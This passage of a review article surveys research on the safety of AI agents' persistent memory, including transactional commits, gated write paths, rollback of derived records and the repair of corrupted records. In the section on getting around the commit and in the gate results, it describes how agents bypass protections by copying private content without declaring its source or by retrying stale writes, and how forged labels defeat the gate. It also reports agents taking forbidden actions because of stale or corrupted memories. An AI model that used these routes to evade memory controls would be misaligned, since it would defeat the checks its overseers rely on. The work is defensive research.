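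These margins partly reflect the choice of cases. Li and colleagues built the tests around six kinds of fault that MemTX is meant to handle, so designs without the relevant feature were likely to fail. Their tests of individual parts are more informative. Removing the conflict check lowered MemTX's score by about 11 percentage points. Removing the permission rules for derived records, or the repair of those records, lowered it by about as much. Sorting repairs by record type made no difference to the scores.

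Isolation itself raised the success rate by 11 points in a scripted version of the main test, from 68.9% when agents could read tentative records to 80.0% when they could not. Isolation levels stricter than "committed records only" brought no further gain.

The main results also don't test the rule that requires an action-safe record, because no transaction in those runs was at the highest risk level. When Li and colleagues later put every transaction at that level, success hardly changed with most models if the store already contained action-safe records. Without such records, MemTX handled 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because agents couldn't see the records they needed.

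### Getting around the commit

In some of the harder cases, an agent rewrites private material as a shared summary and then acts on it. MemTX would block the summary if the agent declared the private record as its source. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring the source, so MemTX had no link to check. Every design failed all of these cases with every model.

A retry can also defeat the conflict check. If an agent tries to save an outdated value after another agent has committed a newer one, MemTX correctly rejects it. But when the agent tries again in a new transaction, the new snapshot already includes the newer value, so the outdated one no longer counts as late. MemTX then compares the authority of the sources and may accept the outdated value. With three of the five models, none of the designs kept the outdated values out.

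Both failures occur because the protections cover only one commit or transaction at a time. Li and colleagues conclude that a record of where content came from must stay attached to the content until the agent acts, and they leave this as an open problem.

### Keeping a rejected record out of the next step

A MemTX agent has tools for staging and committing records. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* (2026) instead proposes a Mediated Write-Path, in which the running agent has no credentials for the store and can only propose records. A single gate controls which records are committed.

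The paper distinguishes two failures that can follow a rejection. The rejected record may leave a trace in the store, such as a row, a search entry or a new version number, or the store may stay clean while the rejected text reaches the agent's next reasoning step. If the gate rejects "Alice graduated in 2015" but the agent still sees it, the agent may tell the recruiter that Alice has eleven years of experience.

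In 150 attack trials, no rejected record left a trace in the store, but rejected text still leaked into the next step. A separate measure, which ties the gate's verdict to the loop of actions and observations, reduced this leakage from 100% to 0%.

Another tested design wrote each record first and judged it afterwards. Its rollback removed the rejected records, but the store's version had already advanced. The records had also been visible until the rollback, so another agent could have copied one.

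These results cover only what happens to material the gate rejects, and the gate can miss harmful material. In one test, it accepted every harmful text because the texts came from permitted sources and contained no suspicious keywords. The gate also depends on accurate labels for the source and type of each record. When a random 20% of labels were wrong, at least 86.7% of the attacks affected by labels still left no trace, but the protection collapsed when an attacker forged the labels.

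### Withdrawing the wrong date

Suppose the false date passes the gate and commits. The agent later derives two records from it, and the recruiter then notices the mistake and withdraws the date. The store contains four records, in the order the agent saved them:

| Record | Text | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice graduated in 2015 | The recruiter's message, misread |
| B | Alice has eleven years of experience | A |
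| C | The recruiter wants shortlists of at most five names | Another message |
| D | Alice is too junior for posts that require twelve years | B |

A rollback of A must also undo B and D but leave C in place. A search for "2015" finds neither B nor D, while a search for "Alice" finds both along with every correct record about her. Undoing everything saved after A would delete C. The system can reliably identify B and D only if it has recorded the links from A to B and from B to D.

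With those links, MemTX would revoke B and D, or quarantine D if it were part of a profile. If the agent had already sent Alice a rejection because of D, MemTX could only log the email. If the agent had saved B without a link to A, the repair would stop at A, and B and D would stay active.

Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in their survey of agent memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that a rollback can be complete only for the derived records that someone has found. Anyone who reports a recovery should therefore state which records they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach.

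### What a withdrawn record leaves behind

A record may continue to influence an agent even after it has been withdrawn. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this with nine scenarios. Most paired an old policy with a newer one that forbade what the old one allowed. One old policy, for example, let agents send personal data to outside companies.

Some memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. In tests, Graphiti returned an invalid policy and ranked it above the new one, and Mem0 did the same with its default filter turned off. Agents using these two set-ups took a forbidden action in 43% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out invalid records before the agent read them reduced it to zero.

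A filter can exclude an old policy only if the memory system has marked it. When the researchers announced the policy change in ordinary text, Mem0 and two other systems stored both the old and new policies and never marked the old one. Graphiti marked it in four of the nine scenarios.

The filter also failed once an agent had recorded its own decision. In some runs, an agent had followed the old policy and saved its decision as a new record in Graphiti. The researchers then gave new agents three related tasks. The filter hid the old policy, but the new agents still took the forbidden action in 72%, 80% and 83% of runs on the three tasks. The filter did not remove the saved decision because it counted as a current record.

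The effect was much smaller when Graphiti's own software selected what to save. It kept the decision as a current record in only 22 of 358 runs, and the new agents took the forbidden action in 8% to 13% of all runs.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, present a method for removing such derived records. It starts from a failed task and a list of the faulty records that caused the failure:

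1. While the agent works, the software records which memories and observations each step uses.
2. After the failure, the method follows these links from the faulty records to everything that may depend on them. Coming later in time is not enough to make a step suspect.
3. It keeps any derived record or conclusion that also has support from outside the affected group.
4. It deletes the faulty records, deactivates unsupported derived ones, and reruns only the steps needed for the final answer.

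For example, a record that Alice has a degree would survive when the false date is withdrawn if the agent had also derived the record from a scan of her diploma. The test for support is lenient, since a plan that sets both a destination and a budget would survive with one sound source, even if that source supported only the destination.

After this repair, the agent answered 85.3% of 150 test cases correctly, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. The repair also needed 41.8% fewer model calls. However, when the agent reused the repaired store, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% after the language model's repairs.

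Wang and colleagues attribute the higher recurrence to rerunning only part of the work. Their method may also contribute, because it deactivates an unsupported record only if the record repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a date or number. "Alice has eleven years of experience" doesn't contain 2015, so it would apparently stay active.

### Why deletion leaves the agent short of information

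Removing a false record doesn't give the agent the true one. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing a coding agent on 150 tasks. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 tasks and stop safely in the other 25. In each task, the researchers left one important record correct, corrupted it or removed it. They also tested whether their StateWise system could repair the corrupted version.

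| State of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Correct and safe, where an operation was needed | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Deletion prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored few of the lost successes. In one example, a record wrongly lists a code branch as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch by force. Deleting the record removes the false information, but the agent still doesn't know that the branch is protected. With the corrected record, the agent submits its changes for review.

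StateWise intervenes when the agent proposes an action with outside effects:

1. It changes or removes one relevant record at a time and has the agent plan again, to find out which records the action depends on.
2. It checks those records by inspecting the current system, or by asking the developer about matters of intention.
3. It replaces faulty records and keeps the old versions for reference.
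4. The agent makes a new plan, and a separate check decides whether it may go ahead. If the validity of a necessary record is still unclear, the agent stops.

The agent did better with StateWise than when its record was correct from the start, so the repair can't explain the whole result. The other checks and the second round of planning presumably helped too. Requiring a person to approve each action also prevented unsafe actions, but the agent then completed only 23.2% of the tasks that needed an operation, because it was still planning from the false record.

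The repairs also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, only long-term memory carried over between tasks. After StateWise had a chance to repair the record in the first task, agents handled 92.7% of the later tasks correctly. The figure was 91.7% with a correct record from the start, 1.0% with a corrupted one and zero with no memory.

Each test involved only one faulty record, and simulated developers answered the questions. Repair also requires a source for the correct value, which an agent may not have.

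### How long an error lasts when records are replaced

Ordinary updates can also remove errors if new records replace old ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that holds at most four records for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most recent failure, and an earlier failure that has since proved useful. A new attempt can replace one of these records.

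Suppose that each update clears an error from its place with probability at least r. The probability that the error survives n updates is then at most (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of updates that the error lasts:

average duration ≤ 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If r is 0.1, an error lasts at most ten updates on average, but the probability that it survives 20 updates can be as high as 12%.

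Updates can also introduce errors. If an update makes a correct record faulty with probability at most g, the long-run share of faulty records is at most

g / (g + r).

With g = 0.02 and r = 0.1, this is one sixth, or about 17%.

In an append-only store, an update never removes a record, so r is zero and the bound disappears. False records stay permanently, but so do true ones, which could be lost in a store that replaces records.

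The bound is measured in updates, not days. If nobody mentions Alice's education again, the agent may never update her graduation year. If the agent keeps misreading the same document, r may be close to zero no matter how often it updates the record.

The scores that RoMeRL uses to rank records could also protect an incorrect record. After each task, the system uses the outcome to adjust the score of every record it retrieved, so a useless record's score can rise because it was retrieved with a useful one. Yang and colleagues did not measure r or g, because they would have needed to know the effect of each record separately.

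Researchers tested how quickly empty records disappear from RoMeRL and from MemRL, a similar system that adds a new record for each attempt. They removed the useful content from 10% of the records saved in the first round and ran nine more rounds. Empty records then made up 0.15% of RoMeRL's store and 1.02% of MemRL's. If every round adds about the same number of records, dilution alone would reduce the share of empty records from 10% to 1%, so MemRL probably removed hardly any. RoMeRL replaced most of its empty records within three rounds, though a plausible false record would probably be harder to displace than an empty one.
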